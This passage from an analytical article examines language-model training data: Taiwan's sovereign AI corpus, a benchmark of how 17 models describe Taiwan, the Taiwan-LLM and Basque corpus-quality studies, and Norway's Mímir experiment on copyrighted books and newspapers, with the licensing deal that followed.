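The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *臺灣主權 AI 訓練語料庫申請須知及使用規範* (2025) requires users to apply for access by describing their project, model and computing resources. Companies, universities and individuals from any country may apply. The ministry aims to decide within seven working days and gives priority to applicants who have contributed text. Before the launch, Chang had argued that an open corpus for international developers might do more good than a national model, because the public may prefer foreign chatbots.

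The corpus had 600 million tokens at launch, more than 1 billion in January 2026, according to a notice from a university in Tainan (STUST's *【轉知】數位發展部「臺灣主權 AI 訓練語料庫」申請事宜* (2026)), and 1.1 billion in March. It had passed 1.5 billion by mid-2026, when the ministry added about 20 million tokens from the Hakka Affairs Council (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *MODA's Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Has Added 20 Million Tokens*). Hakka is a Chinese language and one of Taiwan's national languages. The added collection includes poetry, textbooks, proficiency tests and oral transcripts, but also policy research and academic reports. Such reports are usually in Mandarin, so the collection probably contains well below 20 million tokens of Hakka.

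Compared with what pretraining requires, 1.5 billion tokens is very little:

| Comparison | Tokens | Corpus as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese web text in the rebuilt FineWeb-zhtw | 72 billion | 2% |
| Model with 8 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter | 160 billion | 0.9% |
| Recent large pretraining runs, such as Llama 3's | 15 trillion | 0.01% |

The last figure appears in a 2025 lecture at National Taiwan University. At 20 tokens per parameter, the corpus alone would be enough for a model of 75 million parameters. It grew by about 900 million tokens in its first six to eight months, and at that rate it would take about a century to reach 160 billion. In March the ministry reported that the corpus held more than 80 GB of data, but 1.1 billion Chinese characters take up only about 3.3 GB as plain text, so most of the data must be images, formatting or other material.

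A corpus this small is more useful for continual pretraining of a model that already knows Chinese. It could correct answers like those about the national day, but it is much weaker on ordinary speech. Of the document types the ministry requests, replies to callers on citizens' hotlines and emails to government offices are the closest to conversation. The corpus largely lacks fiction, opinion journalism, jokes, arguments between friends and criticism of the government. A model trained heavily on such text may learn to answer in the style of official correspondence.

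In July 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs announced awards for corpus contributors, including private organisations. Its *115 年度臺灣主權AI語料貢獻獎勵活動簡章* (2026) ranks them solely by the number of tokens they supply, which encourages long documents over varied ones.

### Asking 17 models about Taiwan

The CKIP incident involved one small model. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) tested how widely used models describe Taiwan's status and whether the language of the question changes the answer. Ju-Chun Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and, according to Chang's article on the Basic Act, one of the sponsors of the Act's fair-use clause.

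Ko wrote ten questions in Traditional Chinese and in English, such as "Is Taiwan a country?" and "Who governs Taiwan?", and in February 2026 used a commercial service to put them to 17 models. An answer passed only if it acknowledged the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan), for example by mentioning its elected leaders. Refusals failed, and so did any answer containing a phrase from a list that included "One China principle" and "province of China". Ko scored the answers, and a second person checked the ambiguous ones.

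The benchmark therefore treats Taiwan's sovereignty as the correct position, although most governments do not formally recognise Taiwan as a state. The phrase list makes the scoring stricter, because an answer that mentions the One China principle fails even if it only explains Beijing's view. Some failures may be of this kind, since Ko reports that American models' failed Chinese answers often began by describing the perspective of the People's Republic.

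The table adds up Ko's results by the country of the developer.

| Developer's country | Models | Passed in Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 81 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| France | 1 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| China | 6 | 15 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| All | 17 | 100 of 170 | 101 of 170 |

The developer's country mattered far more than the language of the question. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini, passed every question in both languages, while Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 failed every one. Across all models, the totals for the two languages were almost identical.

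Ko states that 15 of the 17 models showed a language gap, but the published scores differ between languages for only 12. Fifteen is the number of models that fell short of a perfect score. Seven of the 12 did worse in Chinese and five in English, mostly by one or two questions out of ten.

DeepSeek Chat had the largest gap, with five passes in Chinese and one in English, and it was the only gap that was significant in Ko's test (p = 0.046). That test is an approximation that works poorly on small samples. The model passed four questions only in Chinese and none only in English, and an exact test on those four gives p = 0.125. The study is good evidence that Chinese developers' models often reject or avoid Taiwan's position, but weak evidence that any particular model changes its answer with the language.

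The scores also reflect the services that run the models as much as the models themselves. Qwen3 Max returned error messages to several questions, which suggests a filter in front of the model. Another complication is that Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models tested, also powered the AI agent that Ko used as a research assistant to help design the questions and analyse the results.

Ko offers several explanations for the results without testing them. One is that Chinese training text is full of state media and censored platforms. Another is that mainland China has about 60 times as many people as Taiwan and so produces far more text. But population is a poor guide to the amount of text on the web. The crawl-based corpora compared earlier contain only six or eight times as much Simplified Chinese as Traditional, partly because Hong Kong also writes in Traditional characters.

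Ko also blames Taiwan's copyright law for keeping Taiwanese text out of training data. The law plausibly deters Taiwanese publishers and developers, but it has not kept Taiwanese web pages out of Common Crawl, so it probably affects mainly books and paywalled news. Ko suggests that the Chinese models that did worse in English were deliberately tuned for foreign audiences, but acknowledges that this is speculative. Ko did not examine or change the training text, which would be necessary to test any of these explanations.

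### State media in training text

The claim about state media is the easiest to check, because researchers can search open corpora for known outlets. Commercial developers do not publish their training data, however, so *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) concluded that the share of Chinese training text from state-controlled outlets was unclear. It also noted that censorship affects other sources. Baidu Baike, a large mainland online encyclopaedia, is heavily censored, whereas Chinese Wikipedia is uncensored but blocked in the mainland. Counting only articles from state outlets would therefore underestimate the government's influence on the text.

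Some developers choose such text deliberately. *MediaGPT* (2023), a model for the Chinese media industry, was pretrained on about 250 GB of articles from influential Chinese outlets and from English-language outlets with official backgrounds. Its developers considered these sources well written and credible.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), the broadest measurement so far, assembled 118 million state media articles and measured how much state media appears in web crawls. The share was substantial in several low-resource languages and highest, at 17.8 per cent, in Uyghur, spoken mainly in north-western China. State outlets can publish steadily in a language that has few independent websites, so their share can be large even when the number of articles is modest. Ordinary quality filters are unlikely to reduce this share, because professionally written news has the complete sentences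 and regular punctuation that those filters are designed to keep.

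## Taiwan-LLM: a curated mix and what adding web text did

Lin and Chen (2023), two researchers at National Taiwan University, built Taiwan-LLM from a much wider range of Taiwanese text than official documents. *TAIWAN-LLM* describes how they continued the pretraining of Llama 2, the Meta model behind Academia Sinica's chatbot, on 35.1 billion tokens from social media, newspapers, reference works and books. They also trained a version with added web pages from Common Crawl, which scored worse on almost every test, and concluded that the quality of training text matters more than the quantity. Newer models have long since overtaken Taiwan-LLM, but few developers of Traditional Chinese models have published a similar comparison.

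### The corpus

| Source | Documents | Tokens | Share of tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 8.24 million | 16.6 billion | 47.3% | 2,000 |
| News | 8.60 million | 10.4 billion | 29.6% | 1,200 |
| Knowledge base | 3.19 million | 5.7 billion | 16.3% | 1,800 |
| Books | 4,000 | 2.4 billion | 6.8% | 600,000 |

The corpus gets as much text from four thousand books as from two million news articles. Nearly half of it is social media, which Lee Yuh-jye said needs heavy cleaning. The social media documents are about 2,000 tokens each, so they are probably whole discussion threads or long posts, not single comments. Lin and Chen checked the corpus for spam and toxic content, but they approved or rejected entire websites and did not look at individual documents, so "curated" refers to the choice of sites.

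The corpus is smaller than it looks from its token count. *BAILONG* (Chen and Li, 2024) compared several tokenizers on the same Traditional Chinese sentences, and its figures imply that Taiwan-LLM's tokenizer uses about 1.6 tokens per character. At that rate, the corpus's 35.1 billion tokens are about 22 billion characters, between four and five times as many as FineWeb-zhtw's filters kept from a single web snapshot.

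Two rounds of finetuning followed. The first used almost 500,000 sample instructions and conversations. Lin and Chen translated many of the prompts with GPT-3.5 and had the same model write the answers, so GPT-3.5 wrote much of the Chinese in this stage. They wrote only 947 of the conversations themselves, about Taiwanese life. The second round used 20,000 pieces of feedback from users of a public website, keeping only the answers that users had liked.

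### The ablations

Lin and Chen ran ablations, training versions of the model with one component removed or added, to find out what each contributed. They compared the versions on TC-Eval, a set of seven tests that Hsu, Liu and colleagues at MediaTek Research assembled in *Advancing the Evaluation of Traditional Chinese Language Models* (2023). Three of the seven are translations of English datasets. In the table, "web" means about 9 billion tokens of Common Crawl text added to the curated 35.1 billion. All figures are percentages.

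| Test | 13B, finetuning only | 13B, curated | 13B, curated + web | 7B, curated | 7B, curated + web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCD: questions on a Wikipedia passage | 75.81 | 87.57 | 70.08 | 84.11 | 69.80 |
| FGC: questions on news and government notices | 38.00 | 50.00 | 34.00 | 46.00 | 36.00 |
| TTQA: knowledge of Taiwan | 56.31 | 70.87 | 77.67 | 54.37 | 48.54 |
| TMMLU: Taiwanese school and vocational exams | 36.28 | 39.04 | 31.53 | 30.03 | 27.49 |
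| XSum-TC: one-sentence news summaries (translated) | 0.06 | 5.23 | 3.92 | 4.60 | 4.37 |
| IMDB-TC: is a film review positive? (translated) | 93.94 | 92.36 | 79.36 | 86.04 | 59.82 |
| Penguins: questions about a table (translated) | 26.84 | 32.89 | 26.17 | 28.19 | 20.13 |
| Average | 46.75 | 53.99 | 46.11 | 47.62 | 38.02 |

Continual pretraining on the curated text raised the 13-billion-parameter model's average score from 46.75 to 53.99 per cent, level with GPT-3.5 turbo's 53.96. The largest gain was in knowledge of Taiwan. Sentiment classification did not improve, since finetuning alone had already brought the model to 94 per cent.

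Adding web text cancelled the gain. The larger model's score fell by 7.9 points, to slightly below that of the version without continual pretraining, and the smaller model's fell by 9.6. On reading comprehension, exams, film reviews and tables, the 13-billion-parameter model did worse after continual pretraining on 44 billion tokens of Chinese than without it. Its score rose only on TTQA, the test of Taiwanese knowledge, from 70.87 to 77.67 per cent.

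That rise is probably noise. The published TTQA percentages fit a test of 103 questions, so the model went from 73 right answers to 80. A score of 73 out of 103 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 56 right answers to 50 with the same web text. If the web pages had taught the models more about Taiwan, the smaller model should have improved too.

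Two other tests are just as small. The FGC scores are consistent with a test of 50 questions, although Hsu and colleagues describe a set of 750, and the table test scores are consistent with 149. The overall fall does not depend on the three small tests. Averaging the other four gives a drop of 9.8 points for the 13-billion model and 10.8 for the 7-billion one, both larger than the published drops. The film-review scores are consistent with a sample of 5,000, where chance could account for a point or so but not for 13 or 26.

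Comparisons within Lin and Chen's table, where every model took the same test, are much safer than comparisons with scores from elsewhere. Hsu and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 answered every TTQA question correctly, while Lin and Chen reported a score of 55 per cent for GPT-3.5 turbo on a test of the same name. The two teams scored answers differently and evidently used different sets of questions.

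### Quality against quantity

Lin and Chen attribute the fall to noise in the web text and conclude that data quality matters more than "sheer quantity". They report only one result for each version, and a single training run can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the data, but this is unlikely to have happened at both model sizes. Both runs could still share a fault in the data or the training procedure.

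The lesson is harder to accept because adding the web pages made the corpus a quarter larger and also changed its mix, so the experiment did not separate the effects of quality and quantity. Lin and Chen did not try adding 9 billion tokens of curated text instead, or replacing curated text with web text while keeping the total fixed. They also do not say whether they shuffled the web pages in with the rest or trained on them last. Training on them last could have made the models forget some of the curated text.

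Taiwan-LLM also never measured the quality of its web text. The only filter it describes for the web pages selects Traditional Chinese, which is only an early step in FineWeb-zhtw's pipeline. Nine billion of Taiwan-LLM's tokens come to roughly 5.6 billion characters, a little more than FineWeb-zhtw kept from one snapshot after all its filtering. A pipeline that stopped at language selection could have reached that amount with many menus, advertisements and repeated pages left in.

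The film review results suggest that bad prose was not the only problem. With web text added, the 7-billion model scored 59.82 per cent on a question with two possible answers, not far above guessing, and the 13-billion model lost 13 points on a task it had learned from finetuning alone. Advertisements in a fifth of the corpus seem unlikely to destroy the ability to tell praise from complaint. The models had probably become worse at following instructions or answering in the expected form, which would lower scores on every test. Lin and Chen publish no sample answers from these versions, so this is a guess.

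The ablation is decent evidence that web text filtered only by language can harm a model of this kind, but it gives little guidance on the effect of carefully filtered web text.

### A Basque study that points the other way

A year earlier, a study of Basque had found that text quality made surprisingly little difference. For *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?*, Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues (2022) picked 33 websites with good Basque writing, mostly newspapers and local media, and wrote a separate program to extract the text from each. The resulting corpus, EusCrawl, has 12.5 million documents and 423 million tokens. They compared it with the Basque portions of two corpora filtered automatically from Common Crawl: CC100, which is about the same size, and mC4, which has a billion tokens.

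Native speakers judged 100 documents from each corpus without knowing which corpus they came from. They rated 66 per cent of the EusCrawl sample as high-quality, compared with less than 33 per cent of each of the other two. Many Common Crawl documents were incoherent or full of stray page elements, and many mC4 documents were not in Basque.

Artetxe and colleagues then trained a RoBERTa model on each corpus, and a fourth on Basque Wikipedia, all for the same number of steps. RoBERTa models learn by filling in hidden words and do not generate text. The researchers finetuned each model and tested it on five tasks, including classifying texts by topic, detecting sentiment and finding names.

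| Corpus | Tokens | Rated high-quality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC100 | 416 million | under 33% | 67.9 |
| mC4 | 1,004 million | under 33% | 67.2 |
| EusCrawl | 423 million | 66% | 66.5 |
| Wikipedia | 66 million | not rated | 58.9 |

The corpus with the best ratings came third, though the gaps between the first three are small. Artetxe and colleagues concluded that size and range of subject matter count for more than quality. Wikipedia was the smallest and narrowest corpus. EusCrawl did worst of the three larger corpora on the two tests made from tweets, which makes sense because newspapers contain little writing of that sort. The researchers averaged five runs for each score. A single run can mislead, since the Wikipedia model's result on finding names had a standard deviation of 13.1 points.

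The findings of the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Artetxe and colleagues tested their Basque models only on classification and extraction, and they acknowledge that data quality may matter more for a model that generates text, as Taiwan-LLM does. Their web corpora had also passed through general quality filters, though weak ones. Web text could add more in Basque, where the alternative was mostly news, than it could to Lin and Chen's Taiwanese corpus, which already combined social media with news, reference works and books.

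Neither study isolates the effect of text quality, because in both the better text also came from different kinds of sources. A cleaner design would keep the amount of training fixed and change one source at a time, as Norwegian researchers later did with books and newspapers.

### Other recipes for Traditional Chinese

In the same period, other developers in Taiwan trained existing models further on Traditional Chinese text. Their data mixes vary widely, and they justify them mostly with general arguments about good data.

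| Model | Starting point | New text | Main sources | Published test of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-zh (2023) | BLOOM, 1.1 and 3 billion parameters | 11.5 and 13 billion tokens | Web, books, news, Wikipedia, theses | No |
| Taiwan-LLM (2023) | Llama 2, 7 and 13 billion | 35.1 billion tokens | Social media, news, reference works, books | Yes, with and without web text |
| Bailong (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion | 13 billion tokens | Web pages, Wikipedia | No |
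| Breeze-7B (2024) | Mistral, 7 billion | 650 GB | Not disclosed | No |
| PureTC-1B (2025) | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | About 2 billion tokens and 300 MB | News and articles, court judgments | No |

BLOOM-zh came from MediaTek Research and Academia Sinica. In *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese*, Ennen, Hsu and colleagues (2023) estimated that the original BLOOM, a multilingual model, had been trained on only about 150 million tokens of Traditional Chinese, nearly all from Wikipedia. They had 5.2 billion tokens of new text and reached 11.5 billion by repeating some sources much more than others. Books made up about 6 per cent of the distinct text, but the model was trained on them almost eight times, so they made up 20 per cent of the training tokens. Web text, the largest source, was used less than twice, after a filter had removed about half of it.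 The filter dropped documents whose words were poorly predicted by a small model trained on Chinese Wikipedia.

This is a theory of the right mix, with books at the top, but Ennen and colleagues did not publish a test of it. They write that they explored ways to improve the model's Traditional Chinese without harming its other languages, but had space to report only the released model's settings. That model predicted Traditional Chinese text far better than BLOOM, but on the original 64-question TTQA, the 3-billion-parameter version answered 16 questions correctly and BLOOM answered 15.

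For Bailong, a model from the Taiwanese company Innolux, Chen and Li collected around 400 billion tokens in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, converted the Simplified text to Traditional with OpenCC, and kept 13 billion tokens after filtering, deduplication and sampling. The banned-word filter alone discarded about 90 per cent of the Chinese part of OSCAR, a web corpus, as sexual content. About three quarters of the final mix is web text: 35 per cent from Common Crawl, 21 per cent from an English web corpus, 11 per cent from pages on selected sites, and 9 per cent from OSCAR. The selected pages came to about a billion tokens and books to only 100 million.

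Chen and Li added some 27,000 Traditional Chinese tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary, so Bailong's tokens hold more Chinese text on average than Taiwan-LLM's. By their measurements, Bailong's roughly 10 billion tokens of Chinese correspond to about 27 billion of Taiwan-LLM's, so the two corpora are closer in size than their token counts suggest. Their published pretraining experiment compares ways of setting the new tokens' initial values, not sources of training text.

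*Breeze-7B Technical Report* (MediaTek Research, 2024) gives the size of the training corpus as 650 GB but does not break down its contents. At three bytes per character, that would be about 217 billion characters, more than the estimated 124 billion or so for all the Traditional Chinese in FineWeb2. The corpus therefore probably includes a good deal of English, converted Simplified text, or material that is not on the open web. The developers monitored training by checking how well the model predicted unseen textbook-style text. They could use this to detect a run going wrong, but they could not tell from a single run on one mix whether another mix would have done better.

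The smallest model is the one-billion-parameter PureTC-1B. *Efficient Training of Robust Traditional Chinese LLaMA-1B on a Single Consumer GPU* describes one pass over the news and articles, then several over Taiwanese court judgments. The bibliography entry for the news collection leads to a Common Crawl dataset, so some of the "news" may be ordinary web pages. The evaluation measures how often the model produces other languages. The share of answers without any foreign characters rose from 10 to 30 per cent, but the rule also accepts Simplified characters, so it doesn't measure whether the model writes Traditional Chinese. The evaluation covers the trained model only after two further stages of training, so the effect of the court judgments is unknown.

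Later exam results suggest that the starting model mattered more than any of these mixes. On TMMLU+, a larger successor to TMMLU, the Breeze report gives Taiwan-LLM 29 per cent with 13 billion parameters and 28 per cent with 7 billion, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. Two Chinese models with about 7 billion parameters, Qwen1.5-7B and Yi-6B, scored 46 and 45 per cent. Breeze-7B scored 43, but much of that ability was already present in Mistral, its starting model. In a separate test of the models before finetuning, Breeze scored 41 per cent and Mistral 37. *Measuring Taiwanese Mandarin Language Understanding* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which both of Taiwan-LLM's developers co-wrote, also found that models adapted for Taiwan trailed those built mainly on Simplified Chinese. Qwen and Yi differ from Taiwan-LLM in much more than their Chinese text, so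 the gap does not measure the value of that text alone.

Newer recipes still include web text, which makes up a third of the corpus of CantoneseLLM v2, released by Cheng and colleagues in 2026. Taiwan's public corpus held 6.5 billion tokens in December 2026, more than ten times as many as at its launch a year earlier, according to 報新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026). The Ministry of Environment contributed about 3.5 billion of them, more than half, mostly research on water, climate and environmental protection. Twinkle AI, a developer community, has trained small language models on the corpus, and the company 亞太智能 has used Taiwanese text to build models for law, security and finance. The news report gives no scores for these models and does not say how much of the environmental research their developers used.

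## The Mímir experiment: what books and newspapers add in Norwegian

Norwegian has about five million speakers and two written standards: Bokmål, which most people use, and Nynorsk. In 2024 the Mímir project, run by the National Library of Norway and two universities, made a comparison that Lin and Chen's web ablation in Taiwan did not cover. It trained the same model on text with and without copyrighted books and newspapers, and then trained copies of it on one kind of text at a time. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, first posted in December 2024 and revised in 2025) reports that the copyrighted text raised the model's average score by 6.73 per cent. Newspapers alone gave almost as large a gain, while fiction lowered the score.

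### Why Norway could run it

Norwegian publishers must give the National Library copies of what they publish, a system called legal deposit. NTNU's *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts* explains that the library is required by law to collect and preserve this material. The library has digitised much of it, and for Mímir it could draw on nearly half a million books still in copyright and more than 40 million newspaper texts.

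In Norway, as in Taiwan, holding a copy of a book does not give a library the right to train a model on it. In November 2023 Kopinor, which sells copying licences on behalf of Norway's authors and publishers, asked the government for compensation for the use of its members' works in training generative AI, according to *Mimirprosjektet teknisk rapport* (2024), the report on the project by the National Library (Nasjonalbiblioteket). The government wanted evidence to support any negotiations. The Ministry of Culture and Equality gave the library the assignment on 8 December, according to NTNU's *The project "MIMIR" on copyrighted content*. The rights holders consented to the use of their works in the experiment.

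The library's partners were the language technology group at the University of Oslo and NorwAI, a research centre at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. Sigma2, which runs Norway's research supercomputers, supplied computing power.

### Two corpora and 17 models

The researchers built two main corpora. The base corpus has 40.1 billion words and leaves out copyrighted text that publishers control. The extended corpus includes such text and has 82.1 billion words. The base corpus still contains web pages whose writers own the copyright. The experiment therefore measured what publishers' text adds to a corpus that already includes web text, not what a developer would lose by using only public-domain text.

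All 17 models have 7 billion parameters and the architecture of Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. The researchers trained two of the four core models from scratch, one on each corpus, and made the other two by continuing the pretraining of Mistral 7B on the same corpora.

The researchers made nine more models by training the base model for another 10,000 steps, each time on a subset of the copyrighted text, such as fiction or newspapers. A step is one update of the model's parameters after it processes a batch of text. The subsets overlap. One contains only fiction, another contains all the books originally written in Norwegian, and a third contains those same books plus newspapers.

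The last four models are core models finetuned to follow instructions. The project's instruction set has nearly 5,000 examples. Over three weeks, 53 NTNU students wrote them, mostly as questions and answers about Norwegian culture (Gulla, Liu and Zhang, 2026, *NorwAI's Large Language Models*).

According to the National Library of Norway's *The Mimir Project Technical Report* (2025), training the Mímir models took 270,000 GPU-hours on two computing clusters and processors lent by Google. That is 90 times what the HPLT team used for each of its small comparison models, which helps explain why so few developers test their corpus mix.

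The researchers then tested the models on 28 tasks covering nine skills: sentiment analysis, fairness and truthfulness, reading comprehension, world knowledge, commonsense reasoning, command of Norwegian, summarisation, translation, and the variation and readability of the models' writing.

### What each kind of text added

The table gives the change in average score relative to the base model trained from scratch. The newspaper subset's size is estimated from the difference between subsets with and without newspapers, which is 8 to 9 billion words depending on the pair.

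| Text added to base | Words | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| All copyrighted text (the extended corpus) | 42.0 billion | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 8–9 billion | +6.37% |
| Original Norwegian books and newspapers | 22.4 billion | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone gave about 95 per cent of the gain of the extended corpus, with roughly a fifth as much added text. Nonfiction books had about half the effect of newspapers, although they contained more words. Adding nonfiction to newspapers raised the gain from 6.37 to 6.52 per cent, a difference far too small to rely on with one trained model per condition. Adding original Norwegian books, which include novels, gave a worse result than newspapers alone.

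The model trained further on fiction fell below the base model on average, but it did write more varied text.

The extended corpus is 42 billion words larger than base, but the subset of all books and newspapers has only 26.1 billion words. The remaining 16 billion or so are in none of the nine subsets, so the 6.73 per cent does not reflect the value of books and newspapers alone.

### Why the gap shrank for models that began as Mistral

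By contrast, of the two core models that started from Mistral 7B, the one trained on the extended corpus was hardly better than the one trained on the base corpus.

De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. Mistral 7B may have already learned so much from its own pretraining, most of it probably on English, that Norwegian newspapers had less to add. It may also have already trained on copyrighted text, in which case even the "base" version had been exposed to it. Mistral AI has not disclosed the model's training data.

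Some evidence suggests that the second explanation is possible. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norske bøker brukt til å trene KI* reports that in July 2026 researchers from two Norwegian institutions identified books by 27 Norwegian authors in Books3, a dataset that several developers have used, including Meta for Llama. The books included 21 of the 47 titles in Margit Sandemo's popular series *Sagaen om Isfolket*. But the finding concerns Llama, not Mistral, and the books were nearly all fiction, the one kind of text that lowered the average score in Mímir. Books by 27 authors are also very little text compared with the 18 billion words of books in the library's collection. If copyrighted text in Mistral's pretraining did close the gap, it was more likely English books and news, whose benefits reached Norwegian through cross-lingual transfer.

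If general pretraining explains the result, a developer could start from a model trained only on freely licensed English text and still need few Norwegian books. But if the explanation is undisclosed copyrighted text in the starting model's training data, a developer who pays nothing for Norwegian newspapers is still benefiting from books used without payment. Mistral's training data is not fully documented, so distinguishing the two explanations would require repeating the experiment with a starting model that has fully documented data.

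In either case, the result limits how widely the 6.73 per cent applies. The Mistral comparison is the relevant one for developers who use continual pretraining, as Lin and Chen did with Llama 2.

### Extra steps, extra volume and unlike scores

Each subset model had 10,000 more training steps than base, so some of its gain over base may come from the additional training and not from the kind of text. Comparisons among subset models do not have this flaw. The 17 models do not include a clean control, which would be a base model trained for 10,000 more steps on base text.

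If x is the unknown effect of those extra steps, the effect of the newspapers themselves is 6.37 − x, that of nonfiction 3.22 − x and that of fiction −1.40 − x. The differences between these effects don't depend on x, so newspapers beat fiction by 7.77 points and nonfiction by 3.15 points. More training on any decent text probably helps a little, in which case fiction did more harm than the −1.40 suggests, and newspapers did less good than the 6.37 suggests.

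The subsets also differ in size. If every training step covered the same amount of text, training on fiction repeated its 5.3 billion words nearly four times as often as training on nonfiction and newspapers repeated its 20.3 billion. Repetition may have held the fiction model back, but it can't explain the whole ranking, because the newspaper subset is smaller than the nonfiction subset and gave twice the gain.

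The extended model has the opposite problem, because its steps matched those of the base model more closely but its corpus is twice as large. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 140 billion tokens. Even at two tokens per word, the base corpus would supply only 80 billion, so the base model was short of text of any kind. In the Chinchilla formula, doubling the text shrinks the penalty for scarce data by about 18 per cent, whatever the new text is. Another 42 billion words of ordinary Norwegian web pages might have produced part of the same gain, but a language the size of Norwegian probably doesn't have that many good pages. The best practical argument for using the library's newspapers is that they supplied text that wasn't available on the web.

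The averages also need care, because the total adds up scores in different units. Classification tasks are scored by counting right answers. Translation and summarisation are scored by comparing the model's words with a reference text, and good systems can get low numbers on such measures. A rise from 80 to 82 in classification and a rise from 20 to 22 in translation both add two points to the total, although the first is a 2.5% improvement and the second is 10%. A task with high scores can therefore outweigh a task with low ones, regardless of importance. The gaps between newspapers, nonfiction and fiction are wide enough for their order to hold under most ways of averaging, but the gaps between the top three rows in the table are too small for that.

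Few of the 28 tasks test what a model could learn from a novel. Newspapers are full of facts about Norway, short summaries and opinions, which are close to the material in the tests of world knowledge, summarisation and sentiment. Fiction has dialogue, irony, old-fashioned and regional vocabulary, and stories that run for hundreds of pages. Only the tests of variation come close to covering any of this, and fiction helped on those. The newspaper texts average under 200 words each and the books about 37,000, yet no score in the table measures a model's ability to sustain a long piece of writing. The −1.40 per cent is a fair measure of fiction's value for this set of tasks, but a poor measure of its value to a language model in general and a worse basis for deciding what to pay novelists.

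### The core release and NorwAI's corpus

After the experiment, rights holders objected, and the partners put out a smaller release called core. It performed on par with the fuller version, so the removed text had contributed little that the tests could detect. According to Gulla and colleagues, core consists of the openly licensed part of the National Library's Norwegian Colossal Corpus and the Bokmål and Nynorsk pages of two web corpora, CulturaX and an early version of HPLT.

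NorwAI took core into its own corpus. Gulla and colleagues describe three versions of that corpus, with the sizes below in billions of tokens.

| Version | National Library | News partners | Common Crawl | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.38 | 1.08 | 20.41 | 0.13 | 25 |
| 2024 | 9.45 | 2.22 | 36.00 | 3.33 | 51.15 |
| Early 2025 | 21.88 | 5.76 | 51.78 | 8.58 | 88.45 |

Web text more than doubled in size but fell from 82 to 59 per cent of the total. In 2024 the centre dropped the tweets and Reddit posts it had collected for the first version. The contribution from news partners grew fivefold. These partners are the publisher Schibsted, its newspaper VG and the public broadcaster NRK, which also provided transcripts.

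Gulla and colleagues report that the share of copyrighted material has declined substantially while the partners' data has grown. Copyright protects a newspaper article whether or not its publisher is a partner, so the declining category is presumably text that NorwAI used without such a partnership. If so, the centre moved towards news, which Mímir's results favour, through agreements with a few large media companies. A university can do that in a country where a handful of publishers own much of the press, but it is harder for books, which have hundreds of thousands of separate authors.

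The corpus also has more text in Norway's smaller written languages than before. Nynorsk rose from 1.1 to 5.2 per cent of the Norwegian portion, and Sámi, a group of Indigenous languages of the far north, rose from nothing to 0.155 per cent. The Sámi text amounts to at most 137 million tokens, about a tenth of what Taiwan's public corpus held in March 2026.

### Paying the newspapers

On 19 December 2025 the National Library and Kopinor signed a contract covering newspapers. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) gives its terms, and the preamble cites Mímir as proof of the "substantial value" of protected text. The state pays 45 million kroner a year, a sum that rises with consumer prices. Neither side can give ordinary notice to end the arrangement before January 2028. The library may train models on the text of Norwegian newspapers, but not on their pictures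 or on magazines or the trade press. Publishers can withdraw their titles from future training, and the library may not pass the corpus to anyone else.

Under one clause, if the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as a representative organisation, the licence also covers works by people Kopinor does not represent. The library would then not have to trace each author, the step that makes licensing so slow in places like Taiwan.

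The models are free to use, including by companies, with two main restrictions. Nobody may use them to deliberately recreate the training text or to offer the public a substitute for the newspapers. The National Library of Norway therefore does not call the licence open source. It describes the date limit as rolling, so each model may learn from articles published up to a year before its own release. Greger (2026) reports in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul*, an article for a journalists' trade paper, that the library can for now use text only up to the end of 2024. This excludes the newest articles, which are worth the most to publishers.

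The library was scheduled to launch its first models under the agreement on 10 August 2026, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. The models use newspaper text in both pretraining and finetuning, in Bokmål and Nynorsk.

Half of the money goes to the newspapers and half to their journalists. Greger reports that after deductions for freelancers and the news agency NTB, the writers at each paper share their portion equally. Payments are typically 2,000 to 4,000 kroner, but reach 10,000 at some small local papers, where fewer people share the money. Dag Idar Tryggestad, who leads the journalists' union, said that paying people by individual contribution would have cost millions to administer. If the corpus is about the size of Mímir's newspaper subset, the state is paying roughly five kroner per thousand words per year.

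It is uncertain how much the newspapers will improve the library's models. Nasjonalbiblioteket's annual report, *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), predicts that models trained on them will perform far better. The Mímir results suggest a gain of six or seven per cent for a model trained from scratch. However, the agreement allows the library to build on models that others have already pretrained, and explicitly leaves that earlier training outside its scope. In Mímir, copyrighted text made almost no difference to models built this way. The Mímir gain is therefore a reason to pay for the newspapers only if the library trains from scratch, though there may be other good reasons, such as keeping the models lawful or teaching them about Norwegian events that a foreign developer would miss.

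### No money for books

Book authors have received nothing so far. Kopinor's annual report, *Årsmelding 2025* (2026), records that the two sides have agreed on terms for the use of books. The agreement cannot take effect without funding. The government's 2027 budget proposal, presented on 7 October 2026, funds the newspapers' second year but sets aside no money for books.

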